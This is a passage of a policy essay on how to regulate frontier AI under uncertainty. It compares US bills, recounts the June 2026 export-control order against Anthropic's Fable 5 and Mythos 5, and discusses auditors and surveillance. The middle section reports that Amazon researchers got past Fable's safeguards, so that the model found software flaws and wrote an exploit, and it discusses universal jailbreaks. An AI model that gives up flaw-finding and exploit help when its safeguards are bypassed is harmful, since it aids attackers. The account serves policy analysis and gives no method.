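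The decision also depends on how much each side has to prove. In the invented example, a government that had to prove an attack was coming would fail even at a 2% risk, although the restriction would be worth more than twice its cost. If the developer instead had to prove there was no risk, it would fail even at 0.2%.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the draft's terms.

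| Proposal | Main requirement | Likely result if evidence is inconclusive | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before release, with checks by independent organisations | Model stays off the market | Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet government standards, and government evaluators inside the companies test them | Model probably stays off the market | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
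| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations evaluate models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Model probably goes on sale | Revised by Trahan, a Democrat, with no Republican formally on it |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court to block a model | Model goes on sale | Leaked draft that Anthropic has said it will partly revise |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill with Trahan and four others on 23 July, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the July text left developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, pointed to a government power to suspend a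 model's development or deployment. Both descriptions can be right, because the developer would make the first decision and the government would then need grounds to overrule it.

Anthropic's draft puts the heaviest burden on the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), officials would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard seems to exclude a 2% chance of disaster next year. Hashim adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. In the invented example, the judge would have to consider the £400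 million but not the £50 billion. The government's lawyers would surely raise the larger figure anyway.

Involving a court has some merit because a judge does not work for the officials who want the restriction and can examine secret evidence in private. But a court could do that under a lower standard of proof, with instructions to weigh the risk of imposing an unnecessary restriction against the risk of failing to impose a necessary one.

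Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills in Congress. It would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect. By then, open-weight models will probably have caught up with today's most advanced models.

An approval requirement also needs enough staff to assess the models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned that a similar requirement would be only as effective as the testing centre's capacity allowed. A centre with too few staff must either delay every model or approve some that it has barely examined. The institute suggested that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the tests itself faster and more independently than a new industry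 of private assessors.

None of these proposals is law. Supporters will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control. A bill would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The order against Anthropic's models

The American government has already taken a frontier model off the market without any such law. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. This was the first time the United States was known to have used such controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company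 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got round Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The next morning officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a company source says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

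The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to the models without a licence, and set criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to Bloomberg (2026). The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night, Lutnick confirmed that this was the goal, an official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

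Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

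In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said such assessments came from CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called, and that other departments had not needed to review the order. The government has not published the evaluation. An official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but it is unclear from the account whether they came before the letter. If they did, they must have been quick, because Lutnick sent the letter about a day after Jassy's call.

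Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said these flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

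Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, Chinese military intelligence could already get anything Amazon's technique offered from a domestic model. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls.

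The risk of a more serious bypass was a better argument for the government than the flaws themselves. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts, and Fable is the same model behind filters. If a simple request got past the filters once, another might give access to much more dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that officials maintained the bypass had unlocked dangerous capabilities.

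Anthropic replied that it had set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon had got past the filters only within that margin. Testers, including the American government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. This is decent evidence that such a method was hard to find, but it doesn't prove that none existed, and Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually.

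The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved. According to Fortune, White House adviser David Sacks said that the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic said the government had approved Fable's release. Both accounts could be true, since the approval would have come before Amazon's report.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected its first fixes. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. A new filter stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests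 from programmers. In return for the release, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

Lawyers disagree about whether the department had the power to do this. Export rules generally do not cover remote access, which is how people use these models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that the order fitted the export rules badly. Rep. Ted Lieu's office, promoting a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems, said the department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

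On the public evidence, the alarm about Amazon's technique looks exaggerated. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the models had to go offline. But CAISI has not published its view, and it may have found something worse in its tests than Amazon did.

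A pause of under three weeks to investigate a serious report can be justified even if the report turns out to be wrong. The process is harder to defend. An official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set", and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration. But nobody had published where that bar was, or what evidence a developer would need to satisfy officials once its model had crossed it.

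The order also changed the burden of proof for other companies. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Asked why the next company would volunteer, Kessler said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal". OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, American developers already need something close to approval, but no law specifies what they have to show to get it.

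### Secrecy, access and incentives

Outsiders could not check the June evaluation because they never saw it. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department regularly uses such private letters to restrict exports of chip technology to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the letters were replacing open rules that apply equally to everyone.

Some evidence has to stay secret, because publishing a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards would help attackers. But reviewers with security clearance could examine it, and auditors can find serious gaps without redoing the analysis, as GAO did with the agencies' AI assessments.

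Officials could also publish judgements that people can score later. In June, for example, they could have given the probability that somebody would find a universal jailbreak of Fable within 90 days. That would have revealed no secret, and by September anyone could have compared it with what happened. Few of the NCSC's public forecasts are as easy to score.

Scoring forecasts works badly for the rarest disasters. If an agency gave 100 separate warnings of a 2% chance and was right about the odds, there would still be a 13% chance that none of the disasters happened. If the true chance were 0.2% each time, that chance would be 82%. A record with no disasters therefore would not show which estimate was right. Agencies would have to show their accuracy on more common events, and the public would have to hope that it carried over to rare ones.

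The testers' problem is that they depend on the companies they test. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, technical staff to work beside the testers and a "significant compute allocation". This help will probably improve the tests, but CAISI's budget is so small that it may come to need the help and might then hesitate to offend Anthropic. CAISI rejected Anthropic's first fixes, which suggests that it had not become reluctant by June. A legal right of access and enough public money would make such reluctance less likely.

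In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked the Senate to require independent audits, arguing that voluntary audits go only as far as the companies allow. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits, because they could certify themselves. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, sees competition as an advantage. In a collection of statements supporting the July FRONTIER Act on Capitol Releases, he argued for a market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. That could work for common harms such as fraud, because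 a careless auditor's failures would soon become apparent. But an auditor could be careless about catastrophic risks for years without anyone noticing, so it seems safer for the government to license auditors and perhaps to assign them.

Security agencies have their own reasons to exaggerate threats. Officials may face an inquiry if they fail to warn of an attack, but if they warn of one that never comes, they can say that the warning worked. Agencies also compete for money. Kessler defended the June order at a budget hearing, where the export control bureau sought to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. A bureau seeking more money has little reason to tell Congress that a threat was smaller than it first appeared, though nothing suggests that the budget request influenced the order.

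One remedy is to separate the people who assess a threat from those who gain powers or money from it. Kessler said that the assessment function sat outside the export control bureau, which helps a little, but both report to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the letter. Agencies could also publish a list of past warnings and restrictions, including those that proved unnecessary. Legislators would have to accept that a sensible agency will list many false alarms. Otherwise, officials will stop warning them.

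### Surveillance that outlasts the threat

Civil liberties campaigners object that governments use uncertain threat assessments to justify surveillance that then becomes permanent. Officials can credit the surveillance if no attack follows and ask for more surveillance if one does.

The June dispute shows how monitoring can grow through steps that each seem reasonable. Anthropic already required Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It then promised to report malicious activity to the government. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider checking the nationality of people who use AI models, which would mean collecting more personal information.

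Even an accurate filter would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 of a model's 100 million users are planning a serious attack, and a filter flags 90 of them along with one in every thousand other users. The company would report 90 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, probably including novelists and security researchers.

The United States has kept a surveillance programme running for years without good evidence that it worked. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after a leak made it public.

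The case for some monitoring is still strong. Developers need it to detect and stop attackers, and without usage data officials would know even less about how terrorists and fraudsters use AI. The practical question is how to limit it. On 8 June, four days before the order against Anthropic, Senator Schiff introduced legislation on the Defense Department's use of AI, including for domestic mass surveillance (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, 2026). The issue had already divided Anthropic and the government, which put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But rules for the Defense Department would not limit what AI companies report to the police.

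Other common proposals go further. They would require officials to get a warrant before reading a user's conversations, require companies to delete the conversations after a fixed period, and make the law expire unless legislators renewed it. An expiry date offers weak protection by itself, because Congress repeatedly renewed the law behind the phone records programme while the programme was secret. Legislators would also need a yearly count of how many people the system had flagged and how many of them turned out to be dangerous.
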